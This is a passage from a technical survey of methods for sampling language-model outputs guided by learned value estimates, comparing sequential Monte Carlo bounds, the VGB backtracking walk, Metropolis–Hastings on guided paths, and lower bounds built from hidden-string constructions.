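where $\eta$ is at least the largest factor by which one token can raise the *estimate*. It repeats this until it has accepted $N$ particles, then moves to the next length. The total variation distance is at most

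$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^{\star}_h\,\|\,\pi_h)},$$

and the expected running time is of order $N H \eta$. With one particle, the method is just token-level rejection sampling, and with exact values the bound is zero.

The next table applies both bounds to the three-letter example, with an estimate that is too high whenever the latest letter is an a. It assumes 100 letters and an error of 0.1.

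| Estimate after an a | Chi-squared divergence per step | Particles, ordinary SMC | Particles, SMC with rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 1.5 million | 1 |
| 2% too high | 0.0001 | 1.5 million | 96 |
| 20% too high | 0.0083 | 1.8 million | 8,200 |
| Twice the true value | 0.125 | 2.7 million | 120,000 |
| Ten times the true value | 2.0 | 8.7 million | 2.0 million |

Rejected letters add to the figures in the last column. In the row for 20%, $\eta$ is 1.8, so the program draws about 1.5 million letters in all, compared with 180 million for ordinary SMC. In the last row, $\eta$ is 15 and the program no longer has an advantage over ordinary SMC. If every divergence is below $1/H^2$, the required number of particles does not grow with length.

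When the program can list all possible next tokens, it can use the average $\bar V$ directly instead of accepting and rejecting. Golowich and colleagues analyze a version that resamples prefixes in proportion to $\bar V/\hat V$ before drawing new tokens. With restarts, this version needs a number of particles proportional to $H\kappa^2(\kappa-1)^2$, up to logarithmic factors. For small errors, this matches the form of the previous section's hand calculation, where the variance per step was proportional to the square of the bias.

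### A bound based on one-step errors

Zhu and Lu start from two different assumptions. The estimate changes by at most a factor $L$, up or down, when the program adds a token. And its Bellman error, the mismatch with its own average one token later, is at most $\varepsilon_B$. With base-model proposals, an error of $\delta$ then takes at most

$$N = \frac{L^6\, H\, (1+\varepsilon_B)^{6(H-1)}}{2\delta}$$

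particles. Everything here is polynomial except the last factor in the numerator. If $\varepsilon_B = c/H$, that factor stays below $e^{6c}$, which is about 400 for $c = 1$. If $\varepsilon_B$ stays fixed as answers get longer, the number of particles grows exponentially. The following figures are for $L = 2$, 100 tokens and an error of 0.1.

| Bellman error | Sufficient number of particles |
|---|---|
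| 0 | 32,000 |
| 0.001 | 58,000 |
| 0.01 | $1.2 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 0.05 | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 0.1 | $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ |

For accurate estimates, these numbers are better than the average-case bound's because they grow in proportion to $H$ and $1/\delta$ instead of $H^2$ and $1/\delta^2$. However, the ratio bound $L$ excludes hard constraints. In the three-letter example, the value drops to zero after a c, so $L$ is infinite when the base model proposes the letters. Golowich and colleagues limit only how far the value can rise, so sudden drops do not weaken their theorem.

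Drawing each token from the twist-induced proposal removes $L$ from Zhu and Lu's bound, which becomes $\big((1+\varepsilon_B)^4-1\big)H^2(1+\varepsilon_B)^{6H}/(2\delta)$. For a Bellman error of 0.01, this is about 800,000 particles. The bound tends to zero as the estimate becomes exact, so one particle is then enough.

The bound is still loose for small errors. With a Bellman error of 0.0005, it gives about 135 particles, although the guarantee $2H\varepsilon_B$ already puts a single guided answer within 0.1 of the target. Zhu and Lu conclude that SMC with fewer than about $H$ particles may do no better than plain guidance in this error range.

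The twist-induced proposal also takes a lot of computation when each step is a whole sentence, because the program must then estimate $\bar V$ from samples to a relative accuracy of about $\delta/H$. Zhu and Lu's bound on the total running time is then of order $\varepsilon_B L H^5/\delta^3$, up to logarithms, compared with $L^6H^2/\delta$ for base-model proposals, when the Bellman error is of order $1/H$.

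### How the two kinds of error convert

The exponential factor in Zhu and Lu's theorem has a specific origin. Their proof asks how much a particle's current prefix can affect the expected product of its present and future weights. In that product the intermediate estimates cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{V^{\star}(y_{\le h})}{\hat V(y_{<h})} = \frac{V^{\star}(y_{\le h})}{\hat V(y_{\le h})}\cdot\frac{\hat V(y_{\le h})}{\hat V(y_{<h})}.$$

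The last fraction is between $1/L$ and $L$. The fraction before it is the error of the estimate against the true value, which a bound on the Bellman error controls only indirectly. The estimate at length $h$ can differ from its average one token later by a factor of $1+\varepsilon_B$, and the same error can occur at each later token until the end of the answer, where the estimate is exact. Over these $H-h$ steps, the errors can compound to $(1+\varepsilon_B)^{H-h}$. Comparing the best prefix with the worst squares this factor, and the rest of the proof cubes the result, which gives the 6 in the exponent.

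If the uniform value error $\kappa$ is known, there is no need for this chain. In an appendix, Zhu and Lu put $\kappa$ into the proof directly and obtain

$$N = \frac{L^6\,H\,\kappa^6}{2\delta},$$

with no exponential in $H$. They add that this does not contradict their own exponential lower bound, which assumes only a limit on the Bellman error. The two papers therefore agree: a constant error against the true value is affordable, while a constant error at each step may not be.

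The conversions between the two measures are

$$1+\varepsilon_B \le \kappa^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa \le (1+\varepsilon_B)^{H}.$$

The left-hand conversion holds because $\hat V(y_{<h})$ is at most $\kappa$ times the true value, and the average of the estimates one token later is at least the true value divided by $\kappa$, so their ratio is at most $\kappa^2$. The inverse ratio has the same bound. The right-hand conversion follows from the chain of one-step errors just described.

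Converting a value error into a Bellman error can make the bound much looser. An estimate with $\kappa = 1.2$ may have a Bellman error of 0.44, for which the Bellman bound over 100 tokens gives a factor of about $10^{94}$. Using the value error directly gives a factor of only $1.2^6$, or about 3.

Two earlier examples show both situations. In one, the estimate for strings of 0s and 1s lags by one token. In the other, the estimate favors one of two equally good topics by a factor of 1.01 for every token still to come. The table shows how many particles are sufficient under each bound, for answers of 100 tokens and an error of 0.1, and includes the 0-or-1 example with exact values for comparison.

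| Estimate | $\kappa$ | Bellman error | Bellman bound | Uniform bound | Average-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 1.5 million |
| Lags by one token | 1.86 | 0.86 | $10^{166}$ | 35 million | 3.1 million |
| Favors one topic | 2.68 | 0.01 | 7 million | 7 million | 1.6 million |

The lagging estimate has large one-step errors, but they don't accumulate, because each new value corrects the error about the previous token and introduces a new one. The Bellman bound allows for all of these errors compounding, so it exceeds the 66,000 draws needed without guidance by a factor of more than $10^{160}$. The other two bounds also exceed 66,000 at this length. At 1,000 tokens, however, the average-case bound is 310 million particles, while weighting complete answers takes about $10^{48}$ draws.

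The estimate that favors one topic has small one-step errors, all in the same direction. Its value error is therefore as large as its Bellman error allows, and the Bellman and uniform bounds coincide. With 1,000 tokens left, the Bellman error is still 0.01, but the estimate for the favored topic is 21,000 times too high. No theorem about SMC can guarantee that sampling takes little computation in this case just because the Bellman error is 0.01.

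This distinction affects how to train an estimate. Zhu and Lu observe that fitting $\hat V$ to the final scores of complete answers, as FUDGE does, trains it to match the true value, whereas fitting each estimate to the next one trains it to have a small Bellman error. An average one-step error of 1% may look excellent during training and still leave the estimate far from the true value at the start of a long answer.

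Neither approach directly controls the average-case condition. Training usually uses answers from the base model, but the chi-squared divergence averages the effect of underestimates over answers from the target. An estimate can therefore be accurate on nearly everything the base model writes and still be far too low on the rare answers that make up most of the target. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In experiments by Golowich and colleagues, SMC benefited from the estimates even though the measured divergences were much larger than the number of particles.

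### Earlier theory of sequential Monte Carlo

Statisticians had studied the error of SMC long before anyone applied it to language models. *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds for Sequential MCMC and Stability of Feynman-Kac Propagators* (2012) lists central limit theorems, beginning with work by Pierre Del Moral and others, and notes that bounds for a fixed number of particles were less common. We can't tell from a limit theorem whether the cost is polynomial in $H$, because the number of particles needed for the limit to be accurate may itself grow exponentially.

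Most of the fixed-$N$ bounds covered methods that also move particles between resampling steps, using a Markov chain that mixes well over the whole space. The state of such a chain soon becomes nearly independent of its starting point. Partial answers in a language model never become independent of how they began, because a program that only appends tokens cannot change the earlier ones.

*Non-asymptotic Error Bounds for Sequential MCMC Methods in Multimodal Settings* (Schweizer, 2012) is the closest precedent, because it allows for regions that particles cannot move between. Its bounds depend on the largest density ratio between successive distributions, on mixing within each region, and on how much probability shifts between regions over the sequence. For text, every opening is a separate region. In the example with two topics and 1,000 tokens to come, the neglected topic's probability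 rises from about 0.005% to 50% over the intermediate targets, and a shift of this kind makes the bounds large.

Golowich and colleagues explain why this theory doesn't already imply their result. Most of the fixed-$N$ analyses, including Del Moral's, assume that estimates are close to the true values at every prefix. Schweizer's argument can relax that assumption somewhat, but it requires bounding the variance of the running estimate of $Z$, and that variance is exponentially large in the example with the rare opening. Zhu and Lu stay closer to the older theory and take the main expansion in their proof from Del Moral and Emmanuel Rio.

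Intermediate targets were also known to be important before twist functions were applied to language models. In *Error Bounds for Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for Multimodal Distributions*, Paulin, Jasra and Thiery (2015) studied the Potts model, a model of interacting particles in statistical physics, in a setting where earlier methods such as parallel tempering took exponential time. They made SMC run in polynomial time by changing the sequence of distributions between the starting point and the same final target.

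Some results for other problems are much stronger than anything proved for text. *A perturbation theory for Feynman-Kac models and their particle interpretations* (2026) shows that, under its conditions, a particle filter can follow a changing distribution over $H$ time steps with a number of particles that grows only as $\log H$. But the paper measures error at each time step by comparing cumulative probabilities of the current state, which is a point in ordinary space. Sampling an answer to within a small total variation distance is stricter, because the distribution over whole token sequences must be nearly correct.

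## Backtracking and accept-reject corrections to a single path

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) corrects for a poor value estimate by replacing bad partial answers with copies of better ones, so it needs many partial answers at once. Two other methods make the correction while holding a single answer. VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), which Rohatgi and colleagues published in October 2025, sometimes deletes the last token. Zhu and Lu's method generates complete guided answers and applies an accept-reject test to each. Both methods are Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before, and the distribution of states gradually settles.

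### A random walk on the tree of prefixes

All possible prefixes form a tree. The empty prefix is the root, the complete answers are the leaves, and a branch joins each prefix to each of its one-token extensions. Token-level guidance only moves from the root to a leaf, while VGB can also step back towards the root. As before, $\bar V(y_{\le h})$ is the average of the estimate $\hat V$ one token later. At a prefix that is neither empty nor complete, VGB chooses its next step as follows.

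| Move | Probability |
|---|---|
| Stay | $\dfrac12$ |
| Delete the last token | $\dfrac12 \cdot \dfrac{\hat V(y_{\le h})}{\hat V(y_{\le h}) + \bar V(y_{\le h})}$ |
| Add the token $a$ | $\dfrac12 \cdot \dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid y_{\le h})\,\hat V(y_{\le h}, a)}{\hat V(y_{\le h}) + \bar V(y_{\le h})}$ |

At the empty prefix, VGB can only add a token or stay put, and at a complete answer it can only delete a token or stay put. When it adds a token, it picks the token exactly as the guided sampler would. It needs the option to stay put because otherwise the length would alternate between odd and even, and the distribution would never converge. Earlier backtracking methods for language models relied on hand-set rules for when to delete, whereas VGB uses the value estimate to set the probability of deletion.

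Even when the values are exact and there are no errors to correct, the program backtracks. $\hat V$ and $\bar V$ are then equal, so each move is as likely to shorten the prefix as to lengthen it. The length follows a random walk, which takes $H^2$ moves on average to first reach $H$. For 100 tokens that is 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for guidance.

### Why errors at unfinished prefixes cancel

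A chain leaves a distribution $\mu$ unchanged if, for every pair of neighboring states, the probability of being at one and moving to the other is the same in both directions. This condition is called detailed balance. For VGB it holds with

$$\mu(y_{\le h}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le h})\,\big[\hat V(y_{\le h}) + \bar V(y_{\le h})\big]$$

at unfinished prefixes and $\mu(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y)$ at complete answers. (At the empty prefix, the bracket contains only $\bar V$.) The bracket cancels the denominators in the table. Being at $y_{<h}$ and adding $y_h$ therefore has a probability proportional to

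$$\tfrac12\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{<h})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{<h})\,\hat V(y_{\le h}) = \tfrac12\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le h})\,\hat V(y_{\le h}),$$

and being at $y_{\le h}$ and deleting $y_h$ has the same one. The two sides agree whatever the estimate is.

Among complete answers, $\mu$ is proportional to the target, so if the program inspects the walk after it has settled and finds a complete answer, that answer is an exact sample. Errors in $\hat V$ at unfinished prefixes affect only how long the walk takes to settle and how often it is at a complete answer. The score of complete answers must be exact, however, because if the program has only an estimate of $\tau$, the walk settles on the target defined by that estimate.

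VGB generalizes a walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 in work on counting problems. Fixing the first variable of a logical formula leaves a problem of the same kind with one fewer variable, a property called self-reducibility. Anyone who can count the satisfying assignments exactly can therefore sample one uniformly by fixing the variables one at a time, in proportion to the counts. This procedure is token-level guidance with a uniform base model and a score of 0 or 1, where a prefix's value is the fraction of its completions that are valid. In a reduction from 1986, counting errors were amplified from one variable to the next. Sinclair and Jerrum's walk allows deletions, which let it sample almost perfectly even with counts that were wrong by a polynomially large factor.

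### What deletion repairs

In the three-letter example, suppose again that the estimate is 20% too high after every a. When the program adds a letter, it still chooses a 54.5% of the time. But when it moves from a prefix ending in a, it deletes that letter with probability $1.2/2.3$, or 52%, compared with $1/2.1$, or 48%, for a final b. Once the walk settles, the last letter of an unfinished prefix is an a 52.3% of the time, and every earlier letter is equally likely to be a or b, so the bias no longer accumulates with length.

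The estimate lags by one token, so it doesn't help VGB choose between 0 and 1, and VGB adds them equally often. Once a token is added, the estimate for the next token reflects that choice. VGB then deletes the last token in 65% of its moves when that token is 0 and in 41% when it is 1. These deletions restore the target's preference for 1s.

### How long the walk takes to settle

Suppose $\hat V$ is within a factor $\kappa$ of $V^{\star}$ at every prefix and is exact for complete answers. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that after about $H^2 \kappa^4 \log(1/\delta)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, the distribution of a complete answer is within total variation distance $\delta$ of the target.

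The proof follows Sinclair and Jerrum in looking for bottlenecks. The walk can leave the part of the tree below a given prefix only through the single branch above it. The average estimate over continuations of any fixed length is at most $\kappa$ times the prefix's true value, which is at most $\kappa$ times the prefix's own estimate. Summing over all lengths shows that the part below has at most about $2\kappa^2 H$ times the weight of the branch. Once the walk has settled, each step from that part therefore leaves it with probability at least about $1/(4\kappa^2 H)$. A standard theorem bounds the settling time by roughly the inverse square of this probability, which is of order $\kappa^4 H^2$.

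A run may end with an unfinished prefix. The theorem guarantees a complete answer with probability at least $1/(8\kappa H)$, so the program may have to repeat the run on the order of $H$ times, for a total of about $H^3$ steps. Hayes and Sinclair showed in 2010 that making the walk stay longer at the leaves reduces this to about $H^2$, and Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that walks of this kind cannot do better. Each step also requires evaluating every possible token or, if the program uses rejection sampling, making about $C_{\text{tok}}$ draws, where $C_{\text{tok}}$ is the token-level coverage.

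$\kappa$ must be constant, but in the example with two equally good topics it grows exponentially with length. With 1,000 tokens to come, the settled walk still gives both topics equal weight among complete answers. However, only about one step in two million is at a complete answer, compared with one in 2,000 when the values are exact. The walk spends almost all its time near the root, on prefixes whose estimates are thousands of times too high.

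Learned estimates seldom satisfy a worst-case bound, so Rohatgi and colleagues also analyze an average-case condition, which requires the averages of $\hat V/V^{\star}$ and $V^{\star}/\hat V$ over the target's prefixes to be at most some constant $A$ at every length. Under this condition, a few bad prefixes can make the walk too slow to converge in reasonable time. After about $H^5 A^6/\delta^4$ steps, the prefix at a random step of the run still satisfies a weaker guarantee called coverage. This means that the sampler produces each answer at least $\delta/(48 H A^2)$ times as often as the target does, except for answers that make up a fraction $\delta$ of the target's probability. For $H = 100$ tokens, $A = 1.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, an answer may be up to 69,000 times too rare. Coverage is useful for finding one good answer, since enough draws will include one, but it doesn't make the output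 distribution close to the target.

Golowich and colleagues point out that SMC does better under the same condition. Bounded token-level coverage limits the chi-squared divergences in their bound, so SMC gets close to the target in total variation with about $H^2$ particles. However, the SMC bound assumes exact scores for complete answers, which the coverage theorem for VGB does not.

### Stopping at the first complete answer

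In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first complete answer. This avoids choosing a number of steps, but the walk may not have settled by then, and they note that stopping this way can bias the output. With exact values there is no bias, because every added token has the right distribution and deletions don't depend on which token came last.

When the values are wrong, the bias depends on the kind of error, and we can calculate it for the running examples. With the estimate that is 20% too high after an a, the first complete string is within total variation distance 0.04 of the target at any length. With the lagging estimate, it is within 0.16. In both cases, the distance for guidance approaches 1 as strings get longer. More of the bias remains in the topic example. With 100 tokens remaining, the first complete answer is on the favored topic 61% of the time, compared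 with 73% for guidance and 50% for the target. With 1,000 tokens remaining, the first complete answer is on the favored topic 91% of the time.

### Experiments with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues first trained small networks to estimate values in the three-letter task, for strings of 5 to 10 letters. They drew $10 \cdot 2^H$ strings with each method and compared the empirical distribution with the uniform target. VGB had a lower KL divergence than guidance, and the gap widened as the strings got longer. The number of steps VGB took grew roughly as $H^2$ when the networks had 10,000 training samples, but apparently much faster when they had few samples.

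In the bracket task, where each completion has 17 tokens, VGB used the same learned values as the other methods.

| Method | Correct | Different correct strings | Average steps per completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-level guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Blockwise best-of-8, one-token blocks | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

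VGB made far fewer mistakes than guidance and did not lose variety, but it took 23 times as many steps. The version with momentum, also adapted from Hayes and Sinclair, tends to keep moving in the same direction along the tree, which saves steps.

On the 12 difficult prefixes, with true scores at the last position, the error in the positions of opening brackets averaged 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for guidance, and VGB had the lower error on every prefix. Momentum lost this advantage, with about the same error as guidance.

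Rejection sampling, which discards whole answers, is still competitive with VGB at this length, and it is exact. Averaged over the 12 prefixes, rejection sampling from the base model took about 600 steps per correct completion and VGB took about 420. VGB needed fewer steps on 10 of the prefixes, but never by more than a factor of about 2.3. With 17 tokens and a base model that succeeds 1% to 10% of the time, the exponential growth in the number of steps has had little effect yet.

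VGB's time savings are clearer on the parity task. Its strings consist of blocks, and a wrong choice often shows up in the estimate only at the end of a block. A guided sampler that guesses each block correctly half the time and restarts after each mistake needs about 1,000 attempts to complete ten blocks, whereas VGB can delete the latest mistake and keep the earlier blocks. After the first stages of training, VGB found valid strings in less wall-clock time, and its advantage grew with the number of blocks.

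The results for code are weaker. Qwen2.5-0.5B was asked to write a valid test case for a Python function, and the researchers compared 1,000 valid outputs from each method with the target. The error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70 for VGB (standard error 8) and 92 for guidance (standard error 7). For the types of objects in the test cases and the share of distinct outputs (about 37%), the differences were within the noise. VGB was more accurate than guidance when the value network used an average over all the tokens generated so far, but not when the network used only the model's internal state at the last token.

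Backtracking can also improve masked decoding without training. For the story without the letter "e", Rohatgi and colleagues gave every legal prefix of length $h$ the value $\alpha^{H-h}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5. If the legal next tokens have a combined probability $m$, a move deletes the last token with probability $\alpha/(\alpha + m)$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, this is 25% when $m = 0.9$ and 99.7% when $m = 0.001$, so the program usually backs out of a word that it can't finish without an "e". GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent over a broad range of $\alpha$, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

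### Testing whole guided paths

Zhu and Lu use the Metropolis–Hastings test, a general way of turning an approximate sampler into a chain that settles on a chosen target. They designed their version for steps that are whole sentences, whose probabilities they treat as unavailable. To build a path, the program draws $M$ candidates for each step from the base model, evaluates them and picks one in proportion to its estimate. It records the candidates' average estimate, $\tilde V_h$. A complete path then gets the weight

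$$W = \tau(y) \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\tilde V_h}{\hat V(y_{\le h})}.$$

The program keeps one path and repeatedly builds a new one from scratch. Each new path replaces the current one with probability $\min(1,\, W_{\text{new}}/W_{\text{old}})$.

With finitely many candidates, the probability that this procedure produces a given answer is hard to compute. The test avoids this problem by working on an enlarged space, where each state records all the candidates and the choices among them. Such a record has one probability under the actual procedure and another under an ideal one, in which the answer comes from the target, each of its steps occupies a random slot among the $M$, and the base model fills the other slots. In the ratio of the two, the probabilities of the unchosen candidates cancel, as do the base probabilities of the chosen ones. This leaves $W/Z$, and $Z$ cancels when the program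 compares two paths. The test is therefore exact for any $M$, even though the program never computes the probability of a sentence.

The chain converges faster when $W$ varies less. If the Bellman error is of order $1/H$ and $M$ is of order $H^2$, the weights typically stay within a constant factor of one another. Each test then reduces the remaining error by a constant factor, so about $\log(1/\delta)$ tests are enough. The total work is of order $L H^3$ up to logarithmic factors, where $L$ is the largest factor by which one step changes the estimate. The guarantee holds unless some of the averages $\tilde V_h$ are very inaccurate, which happens with small probability.

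This method takes exponential time again when the Bellman error is constant, because it corrects a path only after completing it. With the 20% bias in the three-letter example, it needs about $10^{18}$ guided strings for 10,000 letters, roughly as many as importance sampling from the guided sampler. VGB reaches its first complete string of 10,000 letters after about $10^8$ moves.

### Chains compared with particles

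The next table sets these guarantees beside those for SMC, leaving out logarithmic factors in $H$ and assuming bounded token-level coverage.

| Method | Value error allowed | Total work | Successive rounds | Dependence on error $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMC | constant on average | $H^3$ | $H$ | $1/\delta^2$ |
| SMC with restarts | constant at every prefix | $H^2$ | $H$ | $\log(1/\delta)$ |
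| VGB | constant at every prefix | $H^3$, or $H^2$ if it lingers at leaves | $H^2$ | $\log(1/\delta)$ |
| Metropolis–Hastings on guided paths | Bellman error of order $1/H$ | $H^3$ | $H$ | $\log(1/\delta)$ |

VGB's main disadvantage, shown in the fourth column, is that its moves must run one after another, because each starts where the previous one ended. A program can extend all SMC particles at once, and it can build all the paths for the Metropolis–Hastings tests at once because none depends on the current answer. In the 10,000-letter example, SMC needs about 13,000 particles to guarantee a total variation distance of 0.04, the same as for VGB's first complete string. With that many particles, SMC generates 130 million letters in 10,000 rounds. VGB adds only about 50 million letters but takes 100 million sequential moves.

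The methods also differ in what the designer must know in advance. All of them need a budget, and the right budget depends on errors that nobody can measure exactly. SMC with restarts also needs a bound on $\kappa$ to set its acceptance probability. When each step is a sentence, VGB needs a bound on how far one step can raise the estimate above its average. Zhu and Lu note that the rejection sampling inside VGB fails if this bound is too low and wastes computation if it is too high. Their own method doesn't need this bound, and neither does VGB when it can list every next token.

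Golowich and colleagues show that backtracking is a kind of particle method. Between arriving at a prefix and deleting its last token, VGB adds a token some random number of times, and each addition starts a new excursion through extensions of that prefix. The average number of additions is $\bar V/\hat V$, the weight that SMC gives the prefix when it proposes tokens by guidance. If a particle method gives each prefix this random number of children, independently of the other particles, the collection of prefixes it visits has the same distribution as VGB's. The particle method visits these prefixes in order of length, while VGB follows one path and then backtracks.

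Without resampling to keep the population size steady, most family trees die out early. With exact values, only one in $H + 1$ starts reaches a complete answer before the walk backs out of the empty prefix. The equivalence might allow VGB to run in parallel, but Golowich and colleagues leave open how generally this would be efficient.

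## Limits on all samplers and on particle methods

The polynomial guarantees for sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) and for backtracking all assume that the value estimates are accurate in some sense. Without such an assumption, every sampler that gets information about the score only by evaluating it needs computation exponential in the KL divergence.

### A hidden string

Suppose the base model writes 60 bits, choosing each by a fair coin toss. One string, unknown to the sampler, has a score of 1, and every other string has a score of 0. The target puts all its probability on that string, so sampling from the target means finding the string. The KL divergence of the target from the base model is $60 \ln 2$, or 41.6 nats.

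The task is easy with exact values. A prefix of $h$ bits has value $2^{h-60}$ if it matches the hidden string and zero otherwise, so the program can detect a wrong bit as soon as it draws one. Each bit takes two draws on average, so the whole string takes 120 on average.

Now suppose the estimate is the same for all incomplete prefixes, and only the score of a complete string is informative. Guidance then chooses each bit uniformly at random. The weights in SMC stay equal until the last bit, so resampling copies and drops particles at random, and backtracking deletes right and wrong bits equally often. No cleverer scheme can help, because each failed string rules out only itself. After evaluating $q$ different strings, any program has found the hidden string with probability at most $q/2^{60}$. At a million strings per second, the search takes about 18,000 years on average.

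The base model and the target, and therefore the divergence between them, are the same in both cases. The cases differ in when the program receives information about its choices. With exact values, each intermediate target is 0.69 nats from the previous one. With flat values, the intermediate targets equal the base model for the first 59 bits, so the last step covers all 41.6 nats. The next table covers estimates that are flat up to some length and exact after that.

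| Shortest prefix with an informative value | Nats that fall on that step | Random openings needed on average | Single-bit draws after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.7 | 2 | 118 |
| 11 bits | 7.6 | 2,048 | 98 |
| 21 bits | 14.6 | 2.1 million | 78 |
| 31 bits | 21.5 | 2.1 billion | 58 |
| 60 bits | 41.6 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 0 |

The argument treats the score as a black box. A program that could read the code computing the score might find the string there and output it without searching, much as we can solve the three-letter example by flipping a coin.

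### Lower bounds for every sampler

Zhu and Lu formalize this idea in two theorems. Their model allows a sampler two kinds of query. It can draw a random next token from the base model after any prefix, and it can look up the estimated value of any prefix. It may return an answer only if it has queried every prefix along that answer's path. This rule excludes little, because a sampler that broke it would gain only the chance of one lucky guess. The sampler must stop within a fixed budget, and its output distribution must be within total variation distance 1/3 of the target for every input in a given class.

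The first class contains all inputs in which one token changes the estimate by at most a factor $L$. For this class, the theorem gives a lower bound of order $L^{2H/3}$ on the budget. The proof uses a vocabulary of $L$ tokens, all equally likely under the base model, and a hidden prefix $u$ that covers the first two-thirds of the answer. The estimate is constant over those two-thirds. After that, each token multiplies the estimate by $L$ if the answer began with $u$ and divides it by $L$ otherwise.

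The base model generates $u$ with probability $L^{-2H/3}$, but answers that begin with $u$ end up with a score $L^{2H/3}$ times as high as the rest. These factors cancel, so slightly more than half of the target's probability lies on answers that begin with $u$. A sampler within distance 1/3 of the target must therefore produce such an answer more than a sixth of the time. But until the sampler tries $u$, the results of its queries don't depend on $u$. With $Q$ attempts it finds $u$ with probability at most $Q/L^{2H/3}$, so $Q$ must be at least $L^{2H/3}/6$.

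The second theorem also assumes that the Bellman error, the mismatch between an estimate and its average one token later, is at most $\varepsilon_B$. The budget must then be at least of order $(1+\varepsilon_B)^{2H/3}$, which has the same form as Zhu and Lu's upper bound for SMC but a smaller constant in the exponent. A better estimate lowers the base of the exponential from $L$ to $1+\varepsilon_B$.

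Zhu and Lu prove the second theorem by replacing $L$ with $1+\varepsilon_B$ everywhere, including in the size of the alphabet. An alphabet can't have 1.1 letters, so the proof as written doesn't cover errors below 1, which are the ones of interest. The result survives with a small repair. Use two letters and a hidden prefix of $k$ letters, and let the estimate rise or fall by a factor of $1+\varepsilon_B$ at each of the remaining $H-k$ steps. More than half of the target's probability lies behind the hidden prefix whenever

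$$2^k \le (1+\varepsilon_B)^{2(H-k)}.$$

The following table gives the longest prefix that can be hidden this way in a 1,000-token answer. Any sampler within distance 1/3 of the target must try at least a sixth of the possible prefixes.

| Bellman error | Length of hidden prefix | Possible prefixes | Uniform value error $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 27 | $1.3 \times 10^{8}$ | 16,000 |
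| 0.1 | 215 | $5 \times 10^{64}$ | $3 \times 10^{32}$ |

In the first row the Bellman error is $1/H$, and the construction hides almost nothing. This agrees with the polynomial guarantees for that range.

The last column shows why the lower bounds don't contradict the guarantees for estimates within a constant factor of the true value. When the hidden prefix is complete, the estimate is still flat, but the true value is $(1+\varepsilon_B)^{H-k}$ times the estimate for that prefix and lower than the estimate by the same factor for every other prefix. A bound on $\kappa$ that doesn't grow with length excludes such estimates.

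The construction also limits how far the dependence on $\kappa$ can improve. Each row has about $\kappa^2$ possible prefixes, with the difference due to rounding the prefix length. A sampler whose only guarantee is that its estimates are accurate to within a factor $\kappa$ may therefore need on the order of $\kappa^2$ queries.

Zhu and Lu describe a small Bellman error as the only setting in which a sampler can avoid exponential time, but this holds only for guarantees that assume nothing else about the estimate. The lower bound shows that every sampler fails on some input in the class, so a sampler can still be fast on a particular estimate with a large Bellman error. For example, the estimate that lags by one token has a Bellman error of 0.86 at any length, and SMC still handles it in polynomial time. The theorems also don't establish how often learned estimates resemble the hard ones.

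### Accuracy conditions that are not enough

Training reduces an average error, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that for three natural ways of averaging, a small average error does not guarantee accurate sampling. For each, they construct an estimate that has a very small error by that measure but hides a large part of the target distribution from the sampler.

Suppose the ratio of the true value to the estimate and the inverse ratio both average almost exactly 1 over prefixes generated by the base model. In the counterexample, the base model again generates 60 independent, fair random bits. Only strings that begin with 30 zeros have a positive score. One of these strings, whose second half is hidden, has about half of the target's probability, and the others share the rest equally. The estimate is exact for the first 30 bits and then treats all continuations of the 30 zeros alike.

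For the complete special string, the estimate is about a billion times too low. The base model generates that string once in $10^{18}$ attempts, so this error raises the average ratio by only about one part in a billion. The estimate contains no information about the hidden half. For some choice of that half, a sampler that uses only the estimates therefore produces the special string with probability at most $2^{-30}$, while the target produces it half the time. If the sampler could also evaluate the true score of complete strings, it could find the special string by searching, which would take about half a billion evaluations on average.

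**Additive error.** Standard regression theory bounds the difference between estimate and truth, not their ratio. For a score of 0 or 1, an estimate can always be within $10^{-9}$ of the truth and the program can still need about two billion random openings. This happens in the hidden-string example when the estimate is zero up to 30 bits and exact afterwards, so it is never off by more than $2^{-30}$ (fourth row of the first table).

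Additive error also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, since halving every score halves the error but leaves the target unchanged. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore consider errors of at most $\varepsilon Z$ at every prefix, where $Z$ is the base model's average score. If $Z$ is known, the program can add $\varepsilon Z to every estimate so that none is too low. Some estimates are then much too high relative to small true values, but the target weights prefixes by their true values, so these prefixes are rare under it. Under the target, the average ratio of estimate to true value is at most $1 + 2\varepsilon$, and the average inverse ratio is at most 1. The guarantees for SMC and backtracking rely on these two averages.

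This repair requires a very small additive error when acceptable answers are rare. In the hidden-string example, $Z$ is about $10^{-18}$, so the error must be of that order too. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether the condition suffices when $Z$ is unknown.

Taking the mean squared error of log values turns ratios into differences and removes the problem of scale. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that requiring this error to be small under both the base model and the target is still insufficient if the sampler doesn't have access to the true final scores.

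In the construction, the base model almost always starts with a 1, while the target starts with a 0 half the time. After a 0, the target almost always continues with a hidden string, while the base model continues with fair coin tosses. The estimate is exact after a 1, but after a 0 it gives every continuation the value that the correct one should have, so it can't be used to identify the correct continuation.

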